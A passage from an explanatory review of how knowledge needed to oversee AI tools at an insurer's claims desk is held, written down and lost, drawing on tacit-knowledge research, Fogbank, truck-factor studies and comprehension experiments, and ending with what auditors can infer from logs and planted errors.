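Studies with data address the question less directly. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites a 2024 controlled study by Veitch and colleagues in which remote operators performed worse when they supervised three vessels. That result concerns workload and doesn't show where the operators' knowledge was held. For *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians in the United States and found that the clinicians' teams coordinate through a shared awareness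 of what is going on. The clinicians worried that AI would disrupt this, but their worries mostly concern tools they expect in the future rather than effects they have seen.

Dividing the work among more people doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) describes a proposal to split remote vehicle operation into three central roles, with others in support. But people in different roles see different things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves an agent's overall plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later step. If an insurer gave each of its four tools a separate overseer, all four might approve the claim with the wrong date, because the extracted text looks plausible and the other outputs are consistent with it. Somebody would still have to compare the outputs with the original form.

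### Does "distributed" hide the person who matters?

The supervisor's doubt about the date prevents the wrong payment, and nobody else at the claims desk would have had it. Describing the desk as distributed cognition could therefore make it sound safer than it is. Because the trace passes through four tools, a faxed form, a phone call and two people, a manager might conclude that the knowledge is well spread out and that the insurer could cope without her.

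This worry has some support in the literature. Latour, who admired Hutchins's book, reads it as leaving only a "very lightly equipped human subject" to coordinate everything else. Hutchins acknowledges that critics faulted the book for saying so little about the people in it, and he calls its explanation of how people and things together produce thinking "profoundly incomplete".

His later paper also contains the best reply, in its account of an emergency. A ship's main compass failed as the ship entered a narrow channel, so the crew had to calculate each bearing from a magnetic compass:

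true bearing = compass heading + deviation + magnetic variation + relative bearing

Relative bearing is the landmark's direction measured from the ship's bow. Variation corrects for the difference between magnetic and true north, and deviation corrects for the effect of the ship's metal on the compass. The crew tried several versions of the sum over 38 lines of position and left deviation out of all of them. If the missing correction were three degrees, every line would be three degrees off in the same direction.

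In his 1995 book, Hutchins analysed only the calculations and could not explain how the crew found the missing term. He later went back to the video to look at the plotter's hands. The plotter's lines formed an unacceptably large triangle, so he moved his plotting tool slightly clockwise against one line, then did the same with the next. As he prepared to replot the third, he seems to have realised that it needed to turn clockwise as well. Turning the tool clockwise increases the bearing, so all three bearings needed a small addition, as they would if a term were missing from the sum. Hutchins could trace the discovery up to the final step, but the processes behind that step are "hidden from our view". He suggests that the plotter simply associated the pattern with what he knew about deviation, which is plausible but unproven.

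The trace therefore narrowed a mysterious insight down to one unobserved step, which still depended on one person, and showed what he had in front of him when he took it. At the claims desk, it similarly narrows "the supervisor's experience" down to a doubt about a faxed date that arose between copying a row and opening a form. How much depends on her is a matter of whether anyone or anything else could have supplied that step. The number of tools and records involved is a poor guide to this.

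This reply holds only if somebody traces the work as it happens. The objection is right about an inventory of saved files, because the inventory omits the steps that depend most on the supervisor. Even the visible part of an AI agent's work may not last. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the details are spread over components that can change or disappear.

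## Which parts of this knowledge can be written down?

Suppose the insurer gives the claims supervisor an afternoon to write down everything she knows about checking the four tools. Philosophers, sociologists and economists disagree about how much she could write down and what would stop her from writing down the rest. Most of them were writing about laboratories, factories or software teams, so applying their work to AI oversight is largely inference.

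### Polanyi's bicycle

Polanyi thought that some skills would survive any attempt to describe them. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he worked out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright. A rider who starts to tip steers towards the side they are falling to, and the turn pushes them up again. For a small tilt, the turn they need is roughly

1/r = gθ / v²

where r is the radius of the turn, θ is the angle of tilt in radians, v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second, a tilt of three degrees calls for a turn with a radius of about 49 metres. At 10 metres per second, the radius is about 195 metres. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and Polanyi argued that learning it would not help, because nobody can measure an angle and work out a radius while falling over. A rule can be correct and still be useless as an instruction.

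His explanation concerns attention. A pianist attends to the music and relies on their fingers, and may stumble if they start to think about each finger. The supervisor probably reads letters in a similar way, attending to whether the letter suits the customer and relying on many small features of the wording that she never considers one by one.

Polanyi thought that such knowledge could be communicated in some ways. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) describes a police kit with pictures of noses, mouths and other features, which a witness can use to assemble a face they could not have described. The witness still can't say how they match a remembered nose to a picture. But what people can communicate depends partly on the means available to them, and a supervisor who cannot define a bad letter may have no trouble picking the bad ones out of a pile.

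### Three obstacles to writing it down

The sociologist Harry Collins thought that Polanyi's bicycle example treated several kinds of unwritten knowledge as one. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) sorts this knowledge by what prevents people from writing it down.

Some knowledge goes unwritten because people keep it secret, don't realise that a colleague lacks it, or would need too long to list it all. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge, though much of it is not tacit in the narrower sense used here, because the people who hold it could state it if asked.

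Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance, is held in the body and brain. Collins pointed out that cyclists can't apply Polanyi's formula for balancing quickly enough to stay upright. On a small asteroid, where a bicycle would topple very slowly, a rider could follow it.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community. Cyclists in traffic need it to understand what a driver means by a glance at a junction. That meaning differs between countries and changes over time, so no rulebook stays accurate.

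An older list by Collins, in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), includes abilities that people pass on only "through apprenticeship and unconscious emulation", such as forming acceptable phrases in one's native language. Collins notes that some people expect the physics and chemistry of the brain to explain these abilities one day, while others think they are irreducibly social. The insurer doesn't need to settle this disagreement, since neither side expects the supervisor to write such things down in an afternoon.

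### Copying a laser

Collins had studied the problem in laboratories long before he drew up these categories. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure. Several British laboratories tried to build their own. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins visited them and asked where each had got its information.

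No laboratory got the laser to work from published articles alone, or with an informant who knew about the laser but had not built a working one. The groups that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had built a working laser. Some groups with good contacts still failed, and scientists could not tell whether they had learned enough until they tried to make the laser work.

Some of the omissions from the articles were deliberate. One scientist told Collins that he always gave visitors the truth, but not the whole truth. Other omissions were unintentional. For example, the early builders did not know that one of the electrical leads had to be short. A group that closely copied the layout of a working laser would get a short lead without trying, but a group that worked from a circuit diagram could end up with a long one, because the diagram shows how parts connect but not how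 far apart they are. Visitors could therefore take home important knowledge that neither they nor their hosts knew they had.

Once somebody understood why the lead mattered, anyone could write it down in a sentence. So people can write down more of what they know as they come to understand their own work better.

The laser builders could also tell when something was missing, because a badly copied laser doesn't work. The claims desk lacks that check, since a clerk who has learned the supervisor's habits badly will still produce a spreadsheet full of approved claims.

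### The price of writing things down

Cowan and colleagues, the economists who objected to the loose use of "tacit", focus mainly on knowledge that people could write down but don't, because the benefit wouldn't justify the effort.

A simplified version of the comparison looks like this. A note is worth writing when

n × s > c + k × u

where n is the number of people who will use the note, s is the hours it saves each of them, c is the hours it takes to write, k is the number of times the facts change while the note is in use, and u is the hours each revision takes. Say that two new clerks will join the claims desk this year, and that a good note would save each of them five hours. A note about faxed dates takes a quarter of an hour and needs no revision, so it is obviously worth writing. A detailed guide to the triage model's mistakes takes three hours, and if the supplier updates the model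 every month, each update might call for another two hours of work. That makes 27 hours of writing to save ten.

The sum leaves out the wrong payments that the guide might prevent, which could easily matter more than the clerks' time. It also leaves out the burden on the supervisor, who does the writing and makes herself easier to replace, while the insurer and her successor get most of the benefit. An insurer that wants the guide may have to give her time and a reason to write it.

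This account explains the faxed dates well but the short lead less well, because nobody can weigh the effort of recording a fact that nobody has noticed.

### Fogbank

The best-known case of this kind involves a classified material code-named Fogbank, which is used in the W76, a nuclear warhead that the US Navy carries on submarines. The Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

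The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA had kept few records of the process for making Fogbank, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The production facilities were gone too, except for a small pilot plant.

NNSA recognised the risk and sensibly planned to build a new facility early, practise on the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material. But it carried out each part late or incompletely. The new facility opened about a year late, leaving only one of the two years planned for relearning the process. Work at the pilot plant stopped for lack of money after 2003 and only partly resumed. NNSA dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again, and returned to it only in 2007.

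In March 2007, the final batches of Fogbank turned out to have problems. An emergency effort failed to keep the work on schedule, and NNSA completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby. Some accounts give a total of $92 million because they add the $23 million to the $69 million, which already includes it.

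NNSA disputed part of this. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied that it had lost the knowledge of how to make the material, but conceded that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the job. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* draws on a 2009 article in the Los Alamos laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, which describes how staff reconstructed the process from historical records. The records were enough to recreate a process, but not one that reliably produced usable Fogbank.

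According to the Los Alamos article, the reason was that the new Fogbank was too pure. The purification process used in the 1980s left in an impurity that the finished material needed, and modern methods removed more of it. The original makers did not know that the impurity mattered, and nobody documented, tested or controlled its effect. After investigators found the cause, the team worked out how much of the impurity the material needed, added it in a separate step and monitored it.

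Better records and a few retained experts would not have supplied this fact, because nobody knew it. Staff who stayed in the old plant and used the old methods might well have kept making good Fogbank without ever learning why it was good.

The story is weaker evidence of the harm done by losing experts than people often make it sound. GAO blamed the overrun mainly on poor management of a known risk, and noted that the new facility's one-year delay almost exactly matched the programme's. We can't tell from these accounts how much time NNSA would have saved by keeping its experts.

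### Why good documentation can fail

Microsoft (2016), in its magazine for developers, used Fogbank to argue that even a large investment in documentation will miss things. The computer scientist Peter Naur had gone further in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), which treats a program's code and documents as secondary products. He argued that the main product is the "theory" its programmers hold, by which he meant their ability to explain how the program relates to the activities it supports, say why each part is as it is, and see how a new demand fits into the existing design.

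His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One group wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it. The second group had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. In several important cases, the second group proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the design, even though the documents discussed those facilities at length. Members of the first group saw the problem at once and suggested simpler solutions. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without the first group's guidance, the original structure was still visible, but later additions had made it useless.

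Naur concluded that nobody can rebuild such a theory from documents alone, and that a new team would do better to start again. Two cases from his own experience can't support a claim that strong, and he did not compare them with teams that had coped. But poor documentation can't easily explain the compiler case, because the documents contained the relevant facts. The second group couldn't see which of those facts applied to their problem.

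The same could happen at the claims desk. A clerk may read and accept a written warning that agreement between two tools means little when both use the same extracted text. If the insurer later adds a fifth tool that works from the letter-writing assistant's draft, the clerk has to recognise that the warning also applies to that tool, since the draft came from the same text.

### Three kinds of debt

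*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) applies Naur's idea to software written with AI's help, which is closer to AI oversight. Programmers have long used "technical debt" for the extra work that messy code causes later. Storey adds cognitive debt, the loss of a team's shared understanding of its system, and intent debt, the lack of any usable record of the system's goals, limits and reasons. Technical debt lies in the code, cognitive debt in people, and intent debt in missing or outdated documents.

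Storey describes a team of students on an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking their product in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, none could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. AI makes this lack of understanding more likely because developers can accept generated code without forming any idea of how it works, which they would have to do to write it themselves, even badly.

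The claims desk can reduce cognitive debt without reducing intent debt, and vice versa. Training a deputy reduces cognitive debt but leaves the insurer without a record of the reasons. Writing the reasons down reduces intent debt, but it doesn't improve anyone's understanding if nobody reads them. Storey lists dependence on one or very few people as a sign of cognitive debt, so the desk has plenty of it even when the supervisor makes no mistakes.

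The paper recommends that people record their reasons when they make a decision, because recovering them later is hard and sometimes impossible. It reports that some practitioners disagree and think a team can reconstruct whatever it turns out to need. The Fogbank case gives some reason to doubt this. Storey also warns against having AI generate the explanations, since a team can then have a full set of documents that nobody understands. An AI tool that drafted a manual from the supervisor's spreadsheet would have her corrected dates but not her reasons, and might well make some up.

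*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, most of them articles by practitioners. To keep a team from losing its understanding of a system, the practitioners propose writing down what a change is for, why the developer chose that approach, its trade-offs and any known edge cases. One of them sums this up as "Document the why, not the what." To rebuild understanding that a team has already lost, they rely mostly on working in pairs, reviewing each other's code and walking colleagues through the system. The paper recommends doing both, and suggests sharing knowledge of an AI-assisted change "beyond the developer who supervised the AI".

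This advice is sensible, but nobody in the review has properly tested it. The sources' agreement is also less independent than their number suggests, because many of them respond to a blog post by Storey, who co-wrote the review.

### Sorting the supervisor's five habits

All of the categories apply to the supervisor's habits except bodily skill, such as cycling. Most of the habits combine more than one category.

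| Habit | Why it is unwritten | What she could write in an afternoon | What would make it out of date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distrusting faxed dates | Nobody asked | The rule and the reason for it | A better document reader |
| Rechecking triage scores after an update | Nobody asked, and detailed notes expire quickly | When to recheck, and how many scores | Any update that changes where the model goes wrong |
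| Giving little weight to agreement between tools | She may think it is obvious | A diagram of which tool reads what, with the reason | A new tool or connection |
| Knowing which adjuster to ring | Nobody asked, and part of it belongs to the office community | Names and specialities | Changes of staff |
| Sensing that a letter reads wrongly | She can't readily put it into words, and part of it depends on shared standards of courtesy | A few letters she held back | A new letter-writing model, or new expectations among customers |

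The afternoon would be enough to address most of the items on the list. The faxed dates and the agreement between tools could be dealt with almost completely, and there would also be time to produce a list of adjusters and an instruction to recheck scores after each update.

Somebody would have to watch her work to learn much of the rest. She may not be able to say what makes a batch of scores look bad enough to investigate, or what makes a claim odd enough for a phone call. An observer could ask about each letter as she holds it back, or give her a pile to sort, much as the police kit lets a witness build a face. Researchers have developed methods for eliciting this kind of knowledge. Even so, a clerk would probably need to work alongside her for a while to learn what she and her colleagues regard as a decent letter to a bereaved customer.

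Habits that are easy to write down may not stay useful for long. Her rule about faxed dates takes one sentence, but the next version of the document reader could make it pointless. Her sense of a decent letter is the hardest to record and may stay useful for decades, although her feel for the mistakes of this particular letter-writing assistant could be out of date after its next update. While she is still doing the job, she will probably notice when faxed dates start coming out right. A clerk with a checklist may keep rechecking them for years, or keep trusting something that is no longer reliable.

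She should therefore write down why each rule exists and which version of the tool it applies to. If she writes "Check faxed dates, because this version of the reader confuses 3 and 8 on blurred forms" instead of just "Check faxed dates", her successor will know to try the next version on twenty blurred forms to see whether the rule is still needed.

The five habits are also only the ones the supervisor knows she has. The laser builders could not have listed the short lead, and the makers of Fogbank could not have listed the impurity. If copying each date by hand helps her notice the wrong ones, she probably wouldn't list that either, because she sees the copying as just a chore.

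## How much is lost when the person leaves, and can the exposure be measured beforehand?

The insurer can't learn everything it would lose if the claims supervisor left just by asking her, because she may not know everything she does that matters. It can look at other organisations that lost someone, but the best studies cover German firms and open-source software, not AI oversight. Software engineers try to estimate the exposure before anyone leaves, usually with the truck factor, which relies on records of who wrote what. Those records are a weaker guide to who understands the work when AI does the writing.

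### Unexpected deaths in German firms

The loss from a departure is hard to measure because people usually leave for a reason. If good staff leave a firm that is already failing, their departure will look like the cause of the decline in a simple comparison. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, avoided this problem by studying deaths. They used German social security records to find 33,983 full-time workers who died before the age of 65, at firms with 3 to 30 full-time staff. They excluded anyone who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years, so most of these deaths were probably sudden and allowed no handover. They then matched each worker with a similar one at a similar firm where nobody had died, and compared what happened to the two firms.

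Firms made only 0.40 extra hires per worker death in the first year, 0.23 in the second and 0.08 in the third. Colleagues' pay rose by an average of €187 in the first year, or about 0.7%, and they became slightly more likely to stay. Over five years, colleagues' total extra pay came to €4,241, about 13% of the dead worker's annual earnings. If firms could easily have hired a perfect replacement, a death would not have changed how much they needed their remaining staff.

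These pay rises are only part of the cost. Jäger and colleagues used an economic model to estimate how much replacing a worker would have to cost for firms to respond this way. Their estimates range from 65% to 278% of the worker's annual salary, or roughly €20,600 to €88,300 for the average worker in the study. The lower figure allows for the possibility that colleagues earned more partly because they worked longer hours. Earlier estimates, many of them from surveys of what firms spend on hiring and training, are typically around one month's pay.

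The effects also depended on who had died. After most deaths, pay rose mainly for colleagues in the same occupation, presumably because they could do some of the dead person's work. After the death of a manager, colleagues tended to lose pay, especially those in other occupations, perhaps because they had relied on the manager to make their own work productive. The study counts people who do planning or quality control as managers, so someone who oversees AI tools would probably belong in this group. But the group is small and the estimates are imprecise.

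The study has no data on revenue or productivity, so it can't show whether firms made more mistakes after a death. The insurer's claims desk could replace its supervisor quickly, pay everyone the same as before, and still start approving claims it should have refused. The study also followed only firms that kept the same official identifier throughout the period, so it would have left out any firm that closed because it had lost someone essential.

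### Software projects that lose their main developers

Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and adapt, keep a public history of every change, which shows when their main developers stop contributing and whether anyone takes over. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They counted a developer as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one.

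By this measure, 315 projects (16%) had lost all their main developers at least once. Of these, 128 (41%) recovered, meaning at least one new main developer emerged after the last such loss. In 86% of the recoveries, the project then depended on a single new main developer.

Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the study with 36,464 projects, many of them much smaller, and found that about 90% had lost all their main developers at least once. Only 27% of those projects attracted a new one. Less popular projects may be more fragile, but the rule for counting losses also seems to differ. Nourry and colleagues count a developer as gone after a year without a contribution, which could include the author of a finished program that needs no more changes. Some of the losses in both studies may also have been long breaks. When Avelino and colleagues tested their one-year limit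 on past records, they found that 18% of main developers had returned after more than a year away.

Avelino and colleagues also surveyed 33 of the developers who had taken over. Just over half of those who explained their motives said they were using the software themselves. The most common obstacle was lack of time, followed by difficulty getting permission to change the project's main copy, in some cases because the previous maintainers were no longer around. The insurer could easily avoid the permission problem by ensuring that someone besides the supervisor can log in to all four tools and change their settings.

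The recovery rates don't carry over to the claims desk. An insurer can pay someone to take the job, while most open-source projects have to wait for a volunteer. But the developers who took over could read all the code, and in 59% of the recoveries at least one of them had contributed before the loss. The supervisor's successor might never have checked a claim with these tools. Avelino and colleagues also warn against applying their results to software that isn't open source. And "recovery" shows only that someone now does much of the work, not that they do it well.

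One of their cases shows that having several experts is not always enough. The Point Cloud Library, a large project with more than 2,000 files, depended on six developers. Five had stopped contributing by May 2014, and the sixth stopped in June 2015. The project had support from a non-profit organisation whose website and social media accounts went quiet in 2014. If the experts left because the support ended, the project had a single point of failure, however many people shared the knowledge. An insurer whose overseers all work for the same contractor has a similar problem.

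### When the person who built the AI workflows leaves

There is much less evidence on people who build or oversee AI systems at work. Mousicos (2026), in *The Risks When An AI Leader Leaves a Company*, warns that whole workflows can be left unmanaged when the employee who set up a company's AI tools leaves, and recommends having one or two backup experts. The advice is sensible, and the bank in the Brazilian case study had the same worry, but it is hard to say how often this happens or how much is lost when it does.

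The article cites Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) to show how rare such employees are. The report covers 20,000 people in ten countries who use AI at work, and classes 16% of them as "Frontier Professionals", who use agents for complex work, regularly redesign their workflows around AI, and take part in practices that others can repeat. It doesn't cover what happens when they leave.

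Microsoft asked whether agent workflows, handoffs to people and quality standards were documented and repeatable. The answers give some indication of how much colleagues could work from if the person left.

| Level at which they are documented and repeatable | Frontier Professionals | Other AI users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | 26% | 19% |
| Function, such as finance or sales | 29% | 17% |
| Whole organisation | 25% | 14% |

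Microsoft doesn't state whether people could choose more than one level. The share of Frontier Professionals with documented workflows somewhere is 80% if they could choose only one, but might be as low as 29% if they could choose several. The comparison with other users is partly circular, because taking part in structured, repeatable practices is one of the criteria for being a Frontier Professional. Nobody checked whether the documents exist or whether a colleague could use them.

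### Counting how many people a project can lose

The most widely used way of calculating a truck factor comes from Avelino, Passos and colleagues, in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016). It works as follows:

1. Use the record of changes to decide who counts as an expert on each file. Creating the file earns the most credit. Making later changes to it adds some, and changes by other people reduce it.
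2. Remove the person who is an expert on the most files.
3. Count the files that now have no expert.
4. If more than half have none, stop. Otherwise, remove the person with the most files among those who remain and count again.

The truck factor is the number of people who would have to leave a project before it was in serious trouble. A 2016 study estimated it for 133 popular GitHub projects and found a factor of 1 or 2 in 65% of them.

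The same method could work for AI workflows. Suppose a company has ten. Employee A built six and employee B built four, and each understands only their own. The algorithm removes A first, which leaves six workflows without an expert. That is more than half, so the truck factor is 1.

Now suppose an AI agent revises five of A's workflows. B approves the changes without studying them, and they go into the record under B's name. If the company counts these approvals as expertise, B becomes an expert on nine workflows and A remains an expert on six. The algorithm then removes B first. This leaves only B's original four workflows without an expert, so it has to remove A as well, and the truck factor rises to 2.

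| | A's workflows | B's workflows | Removed first | Left without an expert | Truck factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the approvals | 6 | 4 | A | 6 of 10 | 1 |
| After the approvals | 6 | 9 | B | 4 of 10, then all 10 once A goes too | 2 |

B understands no more than before, and if A leaves, there will still be six workflows that nobody understands, even though by this measure the company now looks safer and B looks like its most important expert. With the 2016 method, B would probably need to approve several changes to each workflow to earn this much credit, because that method gives more weight to the creator. But if the agent created a new workflow and B approved it, B could get the creator's credit immediately.

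The truck factor had weaknesses even before AI wrote much code. When the researchers asked developers of 67 projects about the results, they at least partly agreed in 84% of the valid answers that the method had found the main authors, but were at least partly positive about the truck factor in only 53%. It seems easier to identify who did most of the work than who the project could do without.

A single number can also miss the most important gap. In the original example, B's departure would leave four workflows without an expert, too few for the algorithm to stop. If one of those four sends payments to customers, the company would still be in serious trouble. An accurate list of the workflows that only one person understands would be more useful to a manager than the truck factor.

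### What authorship shows when AI writes the code

*The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that the problem with B's approvals affects every measure of this kind. The truck factor and its relatives assume that people who wrote a piece of code understand it. The assumption was never entirely true, because people forget their own code or paste in fragments they haven't understood. But it was true often enough to be useful, because somebody generally had to write the code, and writing it usually meant forming what Naur called a theory of the program.

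An agent breaks this connection because the person who accepts its code may have studied every line, skimmed it or not looked at it, and the record could be identical in each case. Someone who has never changed a file may also understand it well from reading it. Wheeler concludes that a truck factor for AI-written code still accurately measures who appears in the record, but no longer who knows the system.

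Wheeler thinks the record can't be fixed by any adjustment, such as giving less credit for quick approvals or subtracting the lines that an agent wrote, because it doesn't contain the missing information. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on a change may be studying it, or may have left the window open and walked away.

This is an argument and a prediction, and Wheeler presents no new data, but cites earlier results as signs of a wider measurement problem. In one, a 2025 trial by the AI evaluation group METR, experienced developers took about 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been about 20% faster, which shows that people can misjudge their own work with AI. Wheeler acknowledges that none of these results test whether authorship still indicates understanding.

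Wheeler predicts that in systems built largely with AI, a good measure of understanding will predict how well teams handle new incidents, but the truck factor will not. Teams with a high truck factor but poor understanding should take longer to fix unfamiliar problems and fail more often at the first attempt. Wheeler writes that nobody can run this experiment until a suitable measure of understanding exists, but researchers could already test half of the prediction by checking whether the truck factor predicts incident outcomes less well for AI-heavy systems than for older ones. They would first need to establish how well it predicts outcomes for the older systems, which the paper doesn't do.

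Wheeler's argument is about code, but it applies at least as strongly to oversight. A programmer's record contains some evidence of work, even if an agent did part of it, whereas the claims desk's record is almost entirely approvals. If a clerk approved half the claims for a month while the supervisor was away, the spreadsheet would seem to show two experienced overseers.

### Subtracting the AI's share

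In *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, Cury and Avelino (2025) tried one of the adjustments that Wheeler later rejected. They found code files that linked to the ChatGPT conversations developers had used, and compared the code in each file with the code in the conversation. The average rate of copying was 39%. They then recalculated the truck factors of 24 well-known projects as if developers had copied code at this rate in some of the files.

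Their version of the algorithm decides who is an expert on a file with this score:

score = 5.28 + 0.23 × ln(1 + lines added) + 0.36 (if the person created the file) − 0.29 × ln(lines in the file) − 0.19 × ln(1 + days since the person's last change)

The score rises with the amount a person has written and falls with the time since they last worked on the file. Removing 39% of someone's lines leaves 61%, which lowers the score by about 0.23 × ln(1/0.61), or 0.11. The drop is nearly the same whether the person wrote 200 lines or 2,000. The median drop in the simulation was 0.118, compared with a typical score of about 2.8.

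That small drop changed many truck factors because the algorithm classes each person as either an expert on a file or not. Cury and Avelino tried five scenarios for each project, in which copying affected between 10% and 50% of each developer's files. Of the 120 resulting truck factors, 87 changed, and 86 of those fell, typically by two people.

The simulation shows that the truck factor depends on how one counts AI-written code. It can't show that the lower figures are more accurate, because Cury and Avelino assumed that people learn less from copied code and didn't test anyone's understanding. They also applied the same discount to everybody, so a developer who had checked every copied line would lose as much credit as one who had read none, which is Wheeler's objection.

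In the example with ten workflows, ignoring everything the agent wrote would correctly bring the factor back to 1. But that adjustment would be wrong if B had studied the five workflows and could now run them. The company can't tell whether the adjustment is right without finding out what B knows.

### Do people understand what they produced with AI?

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested this directly in an experiment with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of code alone and another with an AI chatbot. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers did not mention that a test of understanding would follow, because participants might then have studied the code more closely than usual.

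The researchers then planted errors in all three pieces of code, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked participants to find them. The participants had never seen the third piece.

| | Own code | Code produced with AI | Unseen code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
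| Marked places that were not errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants took about 2.7 times as long to find an error in code they had not seen before as in their own code, although one sentence in the paper accidentally reverses this comparison. The times are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and participants.

AI cut the average time to write the code from about 25 minutes to under 15, and participants then spent only half a minute longer looking for errors. For small tasks that seems worthwhile, unless the extra errors they missed are serious. In screen recordings, participants did about the same amount of testing with AI as without it, so they did not use the time they had saved to check the AI's code more thoroughly.

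These results support only part of Wheeler's argument. Participants did much better on code they had produced with AI than on code they had never seen, so a person's name on AI-assisted code was still some evidence that they understood it. But a record of authorship would not show how they had worked, which also mattered. Participants took longer to find errors if more of their final code came from the chatbot, and if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts instead of using their own words.

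The experiment probably understates the problem for people who supervise agents. Each task involved a single short function, and participants were tested soon after the work. They also had to write prompts, move the chatbot's code into the project and get it to pass the researchers' tests, all of which may have taught them something. An agent can do most of that itself. Oertel and colleagues mention another 2026 experiment, by Balepur and colleagues, in which 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. Those who used the agent scored substantially lower on questions about what their code contained and what it was for.

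### What a measure of understanding would need

Wheeler suggests looking at what people can do, such as predicting how the system will behave with inputs they haven't seen, finding where to make a particular change, telling essential from incidental behaviour, and explaining why a design decision was made. Researchers already have ways to measure how well one person understands a fragment of code, but according to Wheeler, nobody has a way to do this continuously for a whole system and the team that runs it.

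A company with ten workflows can use a less ambitious method. It could still calculate the truck factor by removing people one at a time, but count someone as an expert on a workflow only if they have passed a test on it. For a workflow that sorts customers' complaints, an examiner might show B an unusual complaint and ask where the workflow will send it, then ask what B would change if it went to the wrong team. If B passes on the original four workflows but fails on the five that B merely approved, the truck factor goes back to 1. If B passes on all nine, the figure of 2 is justified.

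The questions have to test more than memory. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original. Remembering helps people spot an unwanted change to familiar work, but it may not help when a customer sends something new. Memory also fades and suppliers update their tools, so the company should record the date and tool version with each pass and repeat the test after a major update.

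Asking people how well they understand a workflow would be quicker, but it isn't a good substitute. In the experiment, people who rated their own understanding higher tended to find errors faster. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings rated their understanding of their own code and the AI-assisted code equally, even though the group as a whole did worse on the AI-assisted code. Years of professional experience were no better a guide, and in this small sample people with more experience tended to be slightly slower.

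People can also prepare for a test without learning much. If the examiner asks the same questions every year, B can memorise A's answers. Wheeler accepts that any such measure can be gamed this way, but argues that a rough estimate of understanding is still better than a precise count of authorship. New cases make gaming harder, but somebody has to write them, and when A is the only expert, A may be the only person who can mark the answers.

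Testing two people for half an hour on each of ten workflows would take ten hours of their time, plus the examiner's. A company with hundreds of workflows would have to start with those that could do the most harm. For oversight, the test should also include some wrong outputs, as seeded-error tests do, because a person may be able to explain how a tool works and still miss its mistakes.

The insurer could give the supervisor and a clerk at the claims desk the same 20 claims, including a few with misread dates and a few where two tools give the same wrong answer. If only the supervisor catches these errors, the insurer has learned more about its exposure than it could from the spreadsheet.

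## What can an auditor or outside reviewer establish?

An auditor who spends a few days at the claims desk can try to find out whether the supervisor reviewed the claims, what she based her decisions on, and whether her review catches errors, even without learning to sense when a letter reads wrongly. Each question needs different evidence. Organisations tend to have plenty of evidence that a review took place, because their software records it automatically, but much less about the reviewer's reasons or how well she catches errors.

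### What a log can prove

A log might show that the supervisor opened a claim at 10:02 and approved it at 10:04. Records like this, which some laws require for AI systems, are good evidence that the claim reached her, but not that she checked the date against the original form.

Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose 2% of claims contain an error. A supervisor who caught every error would approve 98% of claims, and one who never checked anything would approve 100%. Statisticians compare such possibilities with a likelihood ratio:

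likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if she checks carefully ÷ probability of the evidence if she doesn't

For a single approval, the ratio is 0.98 ÷ 1, or 0.98. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way, so an approval is only very slight evidence that she is careless. If the auditor plants a misread date that a careful supervisor would catch 90% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time, and she catches it, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5. An auditor who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now think she is 4.5 times as likely to be careful as careless.

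Logs are more useful for exposing bad oversight than for confirming good oversight. If someone approves sixty claims in three minutes, she has three seconds for each, too little time to read a form. Two minutes per claim proves little, because the log doesn't show what she did in that time.

If the supervisor explains her reasons, the auditor may discover a bad rule, such as accepting a date because two tools agree on it. But a good explanation doesn't show that she follows it when she is tired or rushed. To check that, the auditor needs to test her on claims for which somebody already knows the right answer.

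### How financial auditors treat a manager's judgement

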